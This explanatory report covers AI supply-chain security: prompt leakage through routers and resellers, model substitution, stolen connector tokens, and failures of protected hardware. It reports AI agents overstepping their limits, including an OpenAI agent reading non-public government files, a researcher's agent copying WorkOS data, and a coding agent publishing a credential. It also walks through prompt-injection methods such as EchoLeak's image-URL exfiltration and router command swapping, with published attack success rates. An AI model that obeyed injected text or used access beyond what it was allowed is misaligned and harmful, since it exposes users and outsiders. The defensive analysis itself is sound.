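In March 2026, Cursor, which makes a popular code editor, launched a coding model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was based on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot. A user found Kimi's name in an identifier the service returned. Cursor then confirmed the connection, said that most of the computing had gone into its own further training, and admitted that it should have named Kimi from the start. Its competitor Cognition had been somewhat more open in October 2025, saying that its model SWE-1.5 was built on a leading open-source model without naming it.

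Neither case was a security breach. Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights, so a company can run the model on its own machines without sending anything to Moonshot, and Cursor's customers had no particular reason to fear that their code was going to China. But they could not judge this for themselves. In November 2025, CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code under some conditions when prompts mentioned topics sensitive to the Chinese government. After a report like this, customers of a product based on the affected model would need to test whether the weakness had survived the further training, and they can't do so if they don't know that the product uses that model.

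Public model hubs have the same gap. Hugging Face lets uploaders name a base model, and they did so for 22.2% of the flagged models in Nguyen and colleagues' study. The other 77.8% may include both models trained from scratch and models whose uploaders didn't name the base, and users can't tell the two apart from the empty field.

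## What happens to prompts that pass through intermediaries

A buyer who knows which model a product uses may still not know whose computers run it. When the lamp shop's vendor requests a model by name through its router, the router picks an inference provider. If that provider is short of capacity or knows a cheaper supplier, it can forward the prompt to another company, perhaps a reseller that has no computers of its own and forwards it again. Each company deals only with its direct customer and has little reason to say where the prompt went next.

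### Why every company on the path can read the prompt

Each company on the path has to decrypt the request to handle it, so each holds the customer's question and her brother's address as plain text for a while. The router, for instance, reads which model the vendor wants and usually rewrites the request in the format the next company expects before encrypting it again.

Each company can also change the text. Model providers don't normally sign answers, so the vendor's application can't tell whether a reseller has edited one.

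Some resellers buy in bulk. SOCRadar, a security company, describes others that open large numbers of free-trial accounts, resell discounts meant for students and startups, and split one subscription among several customers. Their margins are thin, so they may be tempted to make extra money by selling or exploiting customers' prompts.

Many suppliers offer Zero Data Retention (ZDR), a promise not to store a request or its answer after processing. But the promise binds only the company that makes it. Suppose four companies handle each request, and each keeps the promise for 95% of requests, independently of the others. The chance that nobody stores a given request is

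0.95^4 ≈ 81%

Almost one request in five would then stay on somebody's disk, though the vendor had ticked the box for ZDR every time.

### The Dragos canary study

The best evidence of what happens on these paths is the canary study Moore published for Dragos on November 19, 2026. Moore's team sent its two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November. *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) lists the planted secrets: Amazon keys for an empty account, server passwords, unique web links and references to private code repositories. Each secret went into one prompt to one provider, and Moore controlled the systems where anyone would try to use it, so the team could trace each attempt to a particular prompt.

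Attackers had broken into at least three inference providers, the earliest in mid-July, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes the largest case, in which Dragos had sent about two hundred Amazon keys to one provider during a few short periods in late October. The attacker stole every request from those periods, including some that the provider had rejected before any model ran. The attacker was therefore probably copying requests as they arrived, so deleting them after processing would not have helped. Moore said that a privacy flag doesn't help either when the attacker is already inside.

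The attacker tried some keys within hours. They looked for stored files and other secrets in the Amazon account, and tried to create new users and keys for Amazon's AI models. The account was empty, but the provider was also handling real customers' requests, and Dragos thinks the attacker almost certainly copied those too.

The inference provider Together AI has disclosed that it collected samples of customers' requests for testing, mostly on four days in June and July, and stored them in a private repository on Hugging Face. It says it had authorised the collection. According to Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, one of the company's AI coding agents then put a credential for that repository into public code on GitHub. An outsider used the credential to download the samples, which included five of the planted credentials. TrustList's *Together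 AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* adds that the outsider tested secrets found in the samples. The prompts were at risk because Together had kept them, and a human programmer could have leaked the repository credential just as easily.

Such a breach can reach people who have never heard of the provider. In a separate case in November, the inference provider Fireworks AI disclosed its second security incident, which exposed some conversations with the assistant in the note-taking service Notion (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*). Like the lamp shop's customer, Notion's users had chosen the service they used, not the AI provider behind it.

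Dragos also found people who could read prompts without breaking in. On an online marketplace for AI models, sellers offered the lowest prices, switched on request logging and collected what customers sent. They seemed to be individuals on home internet connections. One, using a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in with them. The same machine tested several of the planted Amazon keys.

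Dragos had sent one of those keys through a different router, which was forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. The router's operator has since told Dragos that the forwarding has stopped. Dragos traced about 2,000 paths and found several hundred systems it could not identify. These may include ordinary network equipment as well as undisclosed resellers, so the number doesn't show how many companies are reading prompts.

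The most frequent activity involved a Chinese AI laboratory that Dragos did not name in the study. The laboratory's systems opened the links in more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models between July and October. They opened about two-thirds of the links in requests marked ZDR (zero data retention) or "no data collection", so the markings gave no visible protection. Prompts that Dragos sent to American companies hosting the laboratory's models set off the same activity, which means that the text, or at least the links, was reaching the laboratory. Reuters later reported that Dragos had identified the laboratory as MiniMax, according to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026).

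### What a used canary token proves

The method reliably shows that a person or program took a secret from a particular prompt. Outsiders can use it without the provider's cooperation, and it found breaches the providers had missed.

It is not as good at showing who is responsible. Someone who looked only at the key that reached the marketplace might have accused the router of stealing it, when the router had passed it to a seller who stole it. Dragos also found that one rented server used secrets from two of the breached providers, and concluded that one attacker had probably broken into both. But someone who bought stolen prompts from two thieves would leave the same trace.

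The study also can't show how common prompt theft is. Two million prompts is a large sample of requests, but the rate of breaches has to be measured across companies. Dividing the three breached providers by the more than 80 on OpenRouter gives about 4%, which means little because Dragos tested widely used services rather than a random sample of OpenRouter's providers.

Any such count would also miss careful thieves. Suppose a thief copies every prompt but tries only 1% of the keys. After 500 planted prompts, the chance that at least one key is tried is

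1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3%

No alarm would ever go off if a thief took business plans or home addresses and ignored the keys, or if a company quietly trained a model on the prompts.

### OpenRouter's response

OpenRouter announced on November 22 that it had removed three providers and withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's offer of one model. It said it had notified all potentially affected customers and was adapting Dragos's method for continuous testing. Endpoints will have to pass validation to regain ZDR status. The findings did not show a breach of OpenRouter itself.

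As of December 1, OpenRouter had not named the providers it removed, and its announcement doesn't say that they were the three that were breached. Phala, which runs models only on specially protected hardware, was apparently one of the providers removed. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) notes that OpenRouter had been sending Phala between 40 and 75 billion tokens a day and sent none after November 11.

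OpenRouter withdrew some of the 125 endpoints as a precaution, so that figure doesn't show how many promises were broken. The announcement also doesn't include the number of leaked requests. OpenRouter notifies only its own customers, such as the lamp shop's vendor, so whether the shop and the customer's brother hear anything depends on the vendor.

Rašić calls the ZDR setting "sort of a wish, not a hard rule", which is fair, since OpenRouter had no routine way to check whether providers followed it. Rašić also argues that there was no security breach and that providers only broke their promises. This is wrong, because attackers had broken into at least three providers. Even a provider that kept its promise could have lost prompts this way.

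### MiniMax's response

*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* summarises a notice that MiniMax published on November 24. MiniMax said that a security monitoring system had extracted links from some forwarded requests, including requests marked ZDR (zero data retention), stored the links in security logs and automatically opened some of them. It said it had turned the system off on the forwarding paths it had confirmed and had deleted the links from its logs. It also said it had found no sign, in the requests it checked, that prompts or answers had reached third parties.

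This is plausible. Security software often opens links to look for malicious pages, and a program is a better explanation for so many opened links than a curious employee. But it would still be a serious failure, because a link can give anyone who has it access to private information. If the lamp customer's order record contained a parcel-tracking link, a program that opened it could see her brother's address.

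Some of the evidence is harder to explain. OpenRouter had warned customers by email that someone opened test links 40 to 130 hours after they were sent to MiniMax's models, according to 송 (2026), in *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다*. A link-safety system would be more useful if it checked links immediately, though it might process them in batches. Dragos also saw a program on another company's cloud try to copy private code repositories mentioned in prompts, and only with the one laboratory's models.

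People opened at least one of the links. The Hacker News reports that someone posted it in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after Dragos had sent the prompt. Within two minutes, people had opened it on three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai. Dragos had disclosed only the link's first eight characters, so whoever posted it must have found the rest in a stored copy. The Hacker News infers that the whole prompt had been stored, but a security log containing only links would have been enough. These people may have been a provider's staff investigating Dragos's complaint, but someone had still kept the link for more than three weeks.

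MiniMax's notice doesn't resolve these points, and deleting the logged links may have made it harder for an outside investigator to resolve them. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, was more cautious than MiniMax. It told customers to assume that any secret they had sent to three of those models through its service had been exposed.

### Routers that change an agent's instructions

A company that can read an agent's prompts can usually also control what the agent does next. If the model answers with a command to install a package, a router could replace the package name with a malicious package's name and leave the rest unchanged. The developer would see an ordinary, successful installation. Obsidian Security's demonstration with Claude Code worked in much the same way, using a gateway that the researchers had taken over.

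*Your Agent Is Mine* (2026) looked for malicious behavior in 28 paid routers bought from online shops and 400 free ones collected from public communities. One paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code into answers. Seventeen used Amazon keys that the researchers had planted, and one took cryptocurrency from a planted wallet.

About 2% of the tested routers tampered with answers. This percentage shouldn't be applied to large services such as OpenRouter, because the researchers looked mostly at cheap and free routers with little reputation to lose. It may also be too low for the routers they tested, because a router that attacks only under certain conditions can behave normally during a short test. Two of the routers used such triggers to avoid detection.

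A malicious operator doesn't have to advertise to receive prompts. Security Arsenal describes a decoy model server that strangers found by scanning the internet. They relabelled it with the names of popular models and added it to directories of free services for developers. It then received a real session from someone's coding agent, including the conversation, a list of the developer's files and the tools that the agent could run. The developer presumably thought the server was running a well-known model. The decoy's operator did nothing with this access, but a malicious operator could have replied with a command for the agent to run.

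### Sellers that supply a different model

A seller can save money by answering with a smaller model than the customer paid for, or with a compressed copy that needs fewer chips. The substitution matters for security as well as quality. If the lamp shop's vendor tests how well its assistant resists hostile product reviews, the results apply only to the model it tested.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a way to check whether a commercial endpoint is serving the model it advertises. The researchers sent the same prompts many times to the endpoint and to a copy of the model that they ran themselves, then used a statistical test to compare the two sets of answers. The test needs many answers because a model's wording varies from one run to the next. Of 31 endpoints offering Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those produced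 by the weights Meta had published.

These 11 sellers were not necessarily dishonest. Compression, different settings or a software bug could change the answers, and some sellers disclose that they compress models. The tests date from the summer of 2024, so the share may be quite different now. The method also needs a trusted copy for comparison, which an outsider can't make for a model whose weights are secret.

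*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) studied unofficial resellers of such closed models, found 17 in use across 187 academic papers, and examined three in detail. About 46% of the tests that tried to identify the model from its answers failed to confirm that it was the advertised model. Three services are too few to represent the market, but if researchers who publish their methods can be fooled, a small vendor probably can be too.

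Sellers can also supply the model the customer requested but change the prompt. One seller that Dragos found adds about 1,000 hidden tokens to every request. If the lamp shop's vendor sent 450,000 requests a month through this seller and paid $0.50 per million tokens, the added tokens would cost it $225 a month. That is a small amount, but the vendor would not know what instructions the hidden text contained.

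### Ways to protect a prompt

The vendor can reduce these risks in several ways, which differ mainly in how many outside companies it still has to trust.

| Protection | Outside companies that can read the prompt | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Buying directly from the model's maker | The maker and its suppliers | A breach or data sharing at the maker |
| Fixing the route | The router and the chosen provider | The provider may forward requests secretly |
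| Keeping secrets out of prompts | The same as before, but they learn less | Some tasks need the data |
| Protected hardware | None, if everything works | Mistakes in the set-up, the code or the chip |
| Running the model locally | None | The vendor has to secure the machine itself |

Buying directly removes the router and any resellers behind it. Dragos considers this the smallest exposure available from a hosted service. The protection isn't complete, because Dragos also saw large American providers revisit links after a request. One kept visiting a link for more than two months after a single request to its search service, which has good reason to open links but not for that long.

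A vendor that wants to keep its router can choose the providers itself. OpenRouter's default settings allow providers that may store data, but the vendor can exclude them and restrict requests to endpoints with zero data retention (ZDR) status. Turning off training in the account settings excludes only providers that train on the data, so requests can still reach others that may store it. Dragos advises customers to check that such settings change where requests go.

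Sending every prompt through one fixed provider gives less protection if the vendor knows nothing about the providers. Suppose the vendor sends 1,000 questions a day, the router spreads them evenly over ten providers, and attackers have broken into one. The attackers get 100 questions a day. If the vendor instead picks one provider at random, there is a 10% chance that they get all 1,000 and a 90% chance that they get none, which also averages 100 a day. A fixed route lowers that average only if the vendor picks better than chance. It also lets the vendor know which provider to question and, after a breach, tell quickly whether its customers were affected. However, the assistant may stop working when the chosen provider does.

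Keeping secrets out of prompts protects them no matter who reads the prompts. The model never needs the access token for the lamp shop's database, because the connector can hold it. It rarely needs the brother's address either. The vendor's application could look up the order and give the model only the delivery day, Thursday, or it could replace the address with a placeholder and fill it in after the model answers. Hong Kong's government similarly bars its staff from entering classified or personal data into outside AI platforms. But the vendor can't stop customers from typing private details into the chat window, and an assistant that corrects wrong addresses has to process them.

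Dragos also suggests that developers put canary tokens in their own prompts. The tokens don't prevent a theft, but the vendor might hear about it within hours instead of months.

Protected hardware is meant to remove the need to trust intermediaries. The model runs in a sealed part of a computer, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The hardware signs a certificate identifying the code running there. The customer's software compares the certificate with the published code, then encrypts the prompt so that only the sealed part can decrypt it. Routers and resellers can forward the prompt but cannot read it. Miller reports that OpenAI was testing such a system in November.

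Attackers got into Phala, one of the companies that already sell this service, through its monitoring dashboard. The server they reached was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. Miller thinks the hardware would have stopped the theft if Phala had used it properly.

NEAR AI's protection was on, but the code running inside it had a flaw. NEAR AI had not set a password for the administrative functions of SGLang, the open-source program that runs its models, and a second bug let outsiders reach them. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) concedes that on November 8 the intruder could have watched requests on one server, including those in confidential mode. The company teemoon had noticed the missing password in August while reviewing NEAR AI's published code, but it missed the two flaws that allowed the break-in. The certificate can only identify the code, which it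 did correctly. Someone still has to check whether the code is safe, and Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services.

Researchers have also attacked the chips. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes an attack that needs control of the server and a device attached to its memory. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that one of two newer attacks on AMD's system can forge the certificate. A remote thief would find these attacks difficult, but the machine's owner is much better placed to carry them out, and the hardware is supposed to protect customers from the owner. For now, protected hardware is a useful extra barrier against resellers and remote thieves, but it doesn't make an untrustworthy provider safe.

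Running the model locally keeps prompts away from all these companies, provided the software doesn't send them elsewhere, as Ollama does in its cloud mode. The vendor can then use only models with public weights, and it has to keep strangers out of the server, which many owners of Ollama servers have failed to do. The cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list costs $6,950. Dragos thinks that for most teams, running models locally makes sense only for their most sensitive work.

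## How AI agents and connectors extend a breach to outsiders

A vendor that runs its own model no longer sends prompts to other companies, but its assistant still keeps an access token so it can look up orders in the lamp shop's database. Anyone who steals the token can read the database without sending the assistant a message.

### Why one vendor holds so many tokens

When the shop installed the assistant, someone clicked a button to let it read orders. The order system gave the vendor two credentials under OAuth, the usual standard for such permissions. The access token lets the vendor read the orders and often expires within hours. The refresh token lasts much longer, sometimes until someone revokes it, and the vendor uses it to get a new access token whenever the old one expires. Nobody at the shop has to log in again, so the assistant can answer questions at any hour.

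The vendor holds a pair of these credentials for each of its 300 shops. Suppose a break-in costs a thief $20,000 in time and tools, and each shop's customer records sell for $500. Breaking into a single shop would lose money, but breaking into the vendor would give the thief access to records worth $150,000. A shop too small to interest a thief on its own can therefore become a target because of the supplier it uses.

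### The Salesloft Drift breach

This happened on a large scale in August 2025. Companies used Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the sales software company Salesloft, to talk to potential buyers on their websites. Many had connected it to Salesforce, the service where they kept their customer records.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how attackers used stolen Drift tokens to access customers' Salesforce accounts from August 8 to at least August 18. The attackers first counted the records in each account. They then exported large amounts of data, which could include names, email addresses, phone numbers and support cases, and searched it for passwords, Amazon keys and tokens for the data service Snowflake. Google's analysts think the attackers mainly wanted these credentials. Austin Larsen of Google told CyberScoop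 that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected, which is an upper estimate of the number of thefts.

Salesloft later reported that the attackers had access to its GitHub account between March and June, before they took the tokens from Drift's cloud environment. On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every Drift token for Salesforce, which shut the attackers out of all the customers' Salesforce accounts at once. Storing the tokens centrally had made them easier both to steal and to revoke, but by then the attackers had had access for at least twelve days.

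Salesloft initially indicated that companies without the Salesforce connection were unaffected. But on August 28, Google confirmed that the attackers had also used tokens for Drift's email connection to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues then advised all Drift customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

The theft also affected people who had never dealt with Drift. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, reported that the attackers had copied the text of its customers' support requests. It found 104 of its own access tokens in the text and replaced them. It also told customers that any password they had pasted into a request was compromised.

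A breach at a vendor can spread to its customers without anyone tricking a chatbot, even if the product has no AI in it. *Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026) describes an attacker who used credentials from an Amazon account associated with Qubole, a data-processing service. Qubole's customers had set up their own Amazon accounts to trust that account, and in October 2026 the attacker used this trust to enter several customers' accounts and collect secrets and stored files. AI products add to the problem mainly because an assistant is more useful with every system it can read, which gives customers a reason to connect more systems.

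### Keys stolen from hosting companies

Companies that host other firms' AI applications hold a similar collection of credentials. An application usually reads its key for the model supplier from an environment variable, which the hosting company has to store. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) lists nine platforms for AI developers that disclosed security incidents in October 2026. According to the public accounts, attackers looked for environment variables, especially ones that gave access to AI models.

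On October 30 Northflank, which runs programs for its customers, told them to assume that attackers had decrypted all their environment variables. That evening it added that users had reported unauthorised use of their AI keys, according to KIberblick's *Northflank* (2026). Two days later Trigger.dev, which runs background tasks for developers, disclosed that an attacker had read the environment variables of some customer organisations (Allam, 2026, *Security Disclosure*). Neither company's first notice gave the number of customers affected.

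Railway, another hosting company, estimates in its *Incident Report* (2026) that the attacker decrypted secrets from at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. Railway believes the attacker wanted AI keys to sell. The stolen keys were used for roughly $740,000 of unauthorised AI use, according to TechRadar's article on the breach (2026). The bills probably fell on a much smaller number of customers, since many of the workspaces would have held no AI key.

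Read and McCarthy followed two stolen company keys from one of these breaches. The thief tested both within 30 minutes of the reported theft, then made between 14 and 120 calls a day to check that they still worked. Heavy use of one key began four days later. In about 30 hours, the thief made about 800,000 calls to AI models, most of them successful, before the key stopped working. The owner could have avoided nearly all of this by replacing the key within three days, but only if it had known its supplier had lost the key.

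WorkOS, which sells login systems to software companies, reported in *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) that someone had used an AI-assisted attack tool to enter an application used by its sales team. Four days later, in *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), it said the intruder was an AI agent belonging to a security researcher, who had been running benchmark tests and had not meant to attack anyone.

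The agent had copied contact details, account histories and summaries of sales calls and support discussions. A limited number of support messages included email addresses of people who used products from WorkOS's customers. The application was open to the internet and accepted a predictable credential meant for local development, so the agent needed little skill to get in. An independent forensics firm confirmed the source, though it was the researcher who gave the assurance that all the data has been deleted.

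The case is also a reason for caution about incident counts. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) reports that vendors disclosed twenty more related incidents in about three weeks after the October list. An attack tool's traces don't show who ran it or why, so some of the incidents in such a count may not be the work of criminals.

### How prompt injection misuses valid access

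An outsider can also misuse the assistant's access without stealing a token. If the assistant follows an instruction hidden in a lamp review, it opens the order database with its own valid token from the vendor's machine, so the database accepts the request.

*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) groups prompt injection with confused-deputy attacks and SQL injection. In a confused-deputy attack, a program with legitimate access uses it on behalf of someone who has none. SQL injection is the kind of flaw that let strangers read LiteLLM's database. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the data separately, but this fix isn't available for prompt injection because a language model has no such separation.

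Stealing data this way usually requires an agent that reads text from outsiders, has access to private data and can send data out, a combination the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". The lamp shop's assistant reads reviews and can open order records. It can also send data out if its chat window displays images from any website, because the assistant can put the brother's address in an image's URL, which the browser will send to whoever runs the site when it loads the image.

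Researchers at the security company Aim showed that an attack of this kind worked on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and documents. They called the flaw EchoLeak. An attacker would email an employee instructions worded as if for a human reader, and this wording got them past Microsoft's filter for prompt injection. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot would retrieve the email along with internal documents and follow the instructions. It would then put confidential text into an image's address, which the browser fetched automatically, without the employee clicking on anything.

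Microsoft confirmed the EchoLeak flaw, rated it critical and fixed it on its own servers. It said in June 2025 that no customers had been affected. EchoLeak was therefore an exposure rather than an incident, though a serious one in a product many large companies had bought.

Newer models resist prompt injection better, though far from completely. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published results from a benchmark built by the security company Gray Swan. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, compared with about 12.5% for the leading Google and OpenAI models of the time. With ten attempts the rate for Opus 4.5 rose to 33.6%, and with a hundred to 63%. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred attempts would almost always succeed:

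1 − 0.953^100 ≈ 99%

The measured 63% is much lower, which suggests that some attacks on the model fail no matter how often the attacker tries. Anthropic reported a success rate of about 1% for attacks on its browser agent, which had additional safeguards.

These models are a year old, and the figures may not hold for their successors. The rates also depend on the attackers' skill and what the agent can do, so they don't show how often real products are compromised. If the 4.7% applied to the lamp shop's vendor, and an attacker put one hostile review on each of its 300 shops, an average of 14 assistants would follow the review's instructions. The outcomes wouldn't be independent, because all the shops use the same model and application. A review that works on one shop may work on nearly all of them, and an attacker can set up their own shop to test it.

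### Add-ons for agents

Users can extend many agents with add-ons, often called skills, which are folders of plain-language instructions for doing a task, sometimes with programs to run. Installing a skill is a bit like inviting a prompt injection, because the agent is supposed to follow the text. A skill can do harm without containing malicious code, for example by telling the agent to download a program from a certain website.

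The best-known measurements concern ClawHub, the skill marketplace for OpenClaw. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and can often read their messages and files. In February 2026, the security company Koi examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and judged 341 (12%) to be malicious. A single campaign accounted for 335 of these, so the figure is better evidence of how easily one group could flood the marketplace than of how many dishonest developers used it.

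In the same month Snyk, another security company, scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub and a second marketplace. It confirmed malicious content in 76 (1.9%). It also reported at least one critical security problem in 13.4%, but that wider category includes honest mistakes such as exposing a password, so it doesn't measure how many skills are malicious.

Both counts are early, and ClawHub soon began to scan uploads for malware, though such scans can easily miss an instruction written in plain English. Connectors also have marketplaces, where OX's survey found MCP servers listed without vetting. An agent that chooses its own add-ons may also fall for descriptions written to persuade it, as a coding agent did in the PromptMink campaign.

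### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's business systems

A company that builds AI models also buys ordinary software, and outsiders may find the software easier to attack. In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that they got in through third-party software for sales, human resources and IT. According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

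Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of systems, but said the intrusion did not reach source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* that it did expose some customer contact and account details. Anthropic also said that Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of its programme for outside researchers. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards and minimised its access to data.

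The 12-hour figure is also disputed. Anthropic told the *Washington Post* that Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to a supplier's (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). If so, the figure covers only the part of the work that succeeded. Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had found no sign of anyone else using the flaws.

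Cathedral sells security and Anthropic has customers to reassure, so each has an interest in its own version of events. But they agree that the breach came through a supplier's product. Neither had named the suppliers by late October, so other companies using the same software could not tell whether they had the same weakness.

An attacker could also take over an AI tool that a company runs for its own staff. Suppose the lamp shop's vendor had an internal assistant that could read every shop's settings and tokens. Someone who broke into one employee's account could ask the assistant for all that data, even if the employee worked with only a few shops. The assistant would need limits as strict as those for the employee using it.

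### When outsiders were told

AI agents being tested at AI companies have also harmed outside organisations. Some of these organisations found out late and could not respond until then.

The longest known delay concerns Services Australia, the government agency that runs the Medicare statistics website. Mario Vuksan of the security company ReversingLabs writes in *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads* (2026) that an OpenAI agent accessed non-public files on the site in June 2026, and that the agency learned of it from an email on September 10. That is a delay of at least 72 days. The dates come from a security vendor's opinion piece rather than from the agency or OpenAI, so they are less certain than an official timeline. They also don't show when OpenAI found out. If it discovered the access only in September, the main failure was in its monitoring, and if it knew in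 June, it waited too long to tell anyone.

Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion by OpenAI's models on July 16, and OpenAI publicly confirmed its part five days later. Anthropic published three cases of its own on July 30 and added a fourth in September after a wider review. Publication dates don't show when a company privately told the organisations concerned, which matters more to those organisations.

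Companies also vary in how quickly they disclose ordinary breaches. Northflank published a notice about two hours after an alarm went off. WorkOS began notifying customers three days after it noticed the intrusion, which was eight days after the first access. In the Drift case, Cloudflare heard from its suppliers on August 23 and told its own customers on September 2, three weeks after the theft of its data began.

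Each company between the breach and the person harmed adds to the delay, because it usually investigates before it warns anyone. If the hosting company, the vendor and the lamp shop each took three days, the customer would hear on the ninth day. The thief in Read and McCarthy's case began using a stolen key heavily after only four days. The customer's brother might hear nothing, since the shop has his address but perhaps not his email.

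### Limiting what an agent can do

The vendor can limit the damage by giving the assistant narrower permissions, using short-lived tokens, or having a person approve its actions. Each measure protects against a different risk.

| Defence | Against a stolen token | Against prompt injection | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | The thief reads less | The agent can reveal or change less | The agent refuses some reasonable requests |
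| Short-lived tokens | The thief has less time, unless they can renew the token | Almost no effect | Low, except for work that runs unattended |
| Human approval | No effect, because the thief doesn't need the agent | Stops some harmful actions | Slower answers and staff time |

Of the three, only narrow permissions clearly help against both. The order system could give the assistant a token that gives access to delivery dates but not addresses, or open an order only when the customer who placed it has logged in. The brother could then no longer ask the assistant when his lamp will arrive, and the shop would have to answer such questions by email. Vendors often ask for broad access so that they don't have to ask every customer for permission again when they add a feature.

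Every system that accepts the credential must also enforce its permissions. The credential stolen from Railway was meant only for completing builds, but an internal scheduling system also accepted it and let the attacker read other customers' build records.

Short-lived tokens offer only limited protection. A one-hour token copied at a random moment will work for another 30 minutes on average, which may be long enough to export a small shop's records. A thief who also has the refresh token can keep renewing access, and The Hacker News reported that the attackers in the Drift case had stolen refresh tokens too. In the Qubole case, the attacker could use Qubole's own credentials to request new temporary access for as long as the customers' accounts trusted them. Removing the refresh token would prevent a thief from using it to renew access, but someone at the shop would then have to log in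 every hour to keep the assistant running.

Human approval works best for actions that are rare and hard to undo. Suppose one in twenty hostile reviews gets the assistant to request a change of delivery address, and a staff member who checks every request catches nine in ten of the bad ones. An attacker would then need 200 reviews on average for one success, instead of 20. By then the staff member would have blocked about nine strange requests and should be suspicious. If the shop gets 40 genuine address changes a day and each check takes a minute, checking them takes 40 minutes a day.

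Approving every look-up would be much less practical. Checking 1,000 questions a day at 30 seconds each would take more than eight hours, so the shop might as well answer the questions itself. Staff who approve hundreds of harmless requests in a row also tend to stop reading them, so the nine-in-ten rate would probably fall.

Some other limits barely reduce usefulness. Okta, which makes login software, reported that someone had tried to use a stolen Drift token on its Salesforce account and failed, because the account accepted connections only from approved internet addresses. Capping the number of records an assistant can open can also help. If the lamp shop has 50,000 orders on file and its assistant may open 500 a day, a thief would need 100 days to copy them all. The shop might have to raise the cap before Christmas, when more customers ask where their parcels are.

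## What component lists, signatures and audits can show

The lamp shop's staff can cap the number of orders its assistant opens because they know the assistant has a token for the database. They can't set limits on the router, the inference provider or most of the packages, because they don't know these exist. Component lists, digital signatures, build records and outside audits are the usual ways to make such parts visible.

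### A bill of materials for the shop's assistant

An ordinary bill of materials lists a product's software. An AI bill of materials also covers models, their training data and the outside services the product uses. A program usually generates the list from the files where developers name the packages they want. Here is a shortened, invented example for the lamp shop's assistant.

| Kind | Component | Version | Source | Other details |
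|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package | litellm | 1.106.2 | PyPI | File fingerprint; the vendor chose it |
| Package | tidy-dates | 2.4.1 | PyPI | File fingerprint; another package needs it |
| Model | review-sorter | 3 | Model hub | Pickle file; base model not stated |
| Data | Training data for review-sorter | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Service | Chat model | Name only | Router | Inference provider varies |
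| Service | Order database | None | The shop | Connector reads names, addresses and orders |

The package rows are the most useful. If someone warns that a certain version of tidy-dates steals keys, the vendor can check the list in seconds to see whether it has that version, even though nobody there chose the package. The model row shows that review-sorter is a pickle file, which can run code when it loads.

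The service rows are much weaker because the vendor can list the router but not a reseller that the router or a provider uses secretly. The list also doesn't show whether any component is safe.

### How complete the lists are

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face Models*, generated component lists for 97,940 models with an open-source tool from the security organisation OWASP. They excluded models with 100 downloads or fewer, which left about 3% of the 2.9 million public models on Hugging Face. The lists contained every required field, but fields specific to AI, such as a model's limitations and safety risks, were often missing or poorly covered.

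A component list's required fields cover little more than the format's basic structure and the model's identity, so a list can pass a format check and still give a buyer little information. The tool scores whether a field has content, not whether the content is true. A better tool would help only a little, because much of the missing information isn't on the model's page either.

A developer can avoid this problem by recording the information during training. *AIGen* (2026) presents a tool that does this and then uses a language model to write the descriptions. In a test on eight projects, it produced 124 fields, of which 59% were free of errors, 32% had minor omissions, and the rest, about 11 fields, had bigger problems. The method can't help a buyer who has only the finished model.

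Lists of ordinary packages have gaps too. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) tested tools against a carefully built list of the packages that projects declared. The two best tools found 58.5% and 43% of them. If the vendor's application had 200 packages and the better tool found the same share, its list would omit 83.

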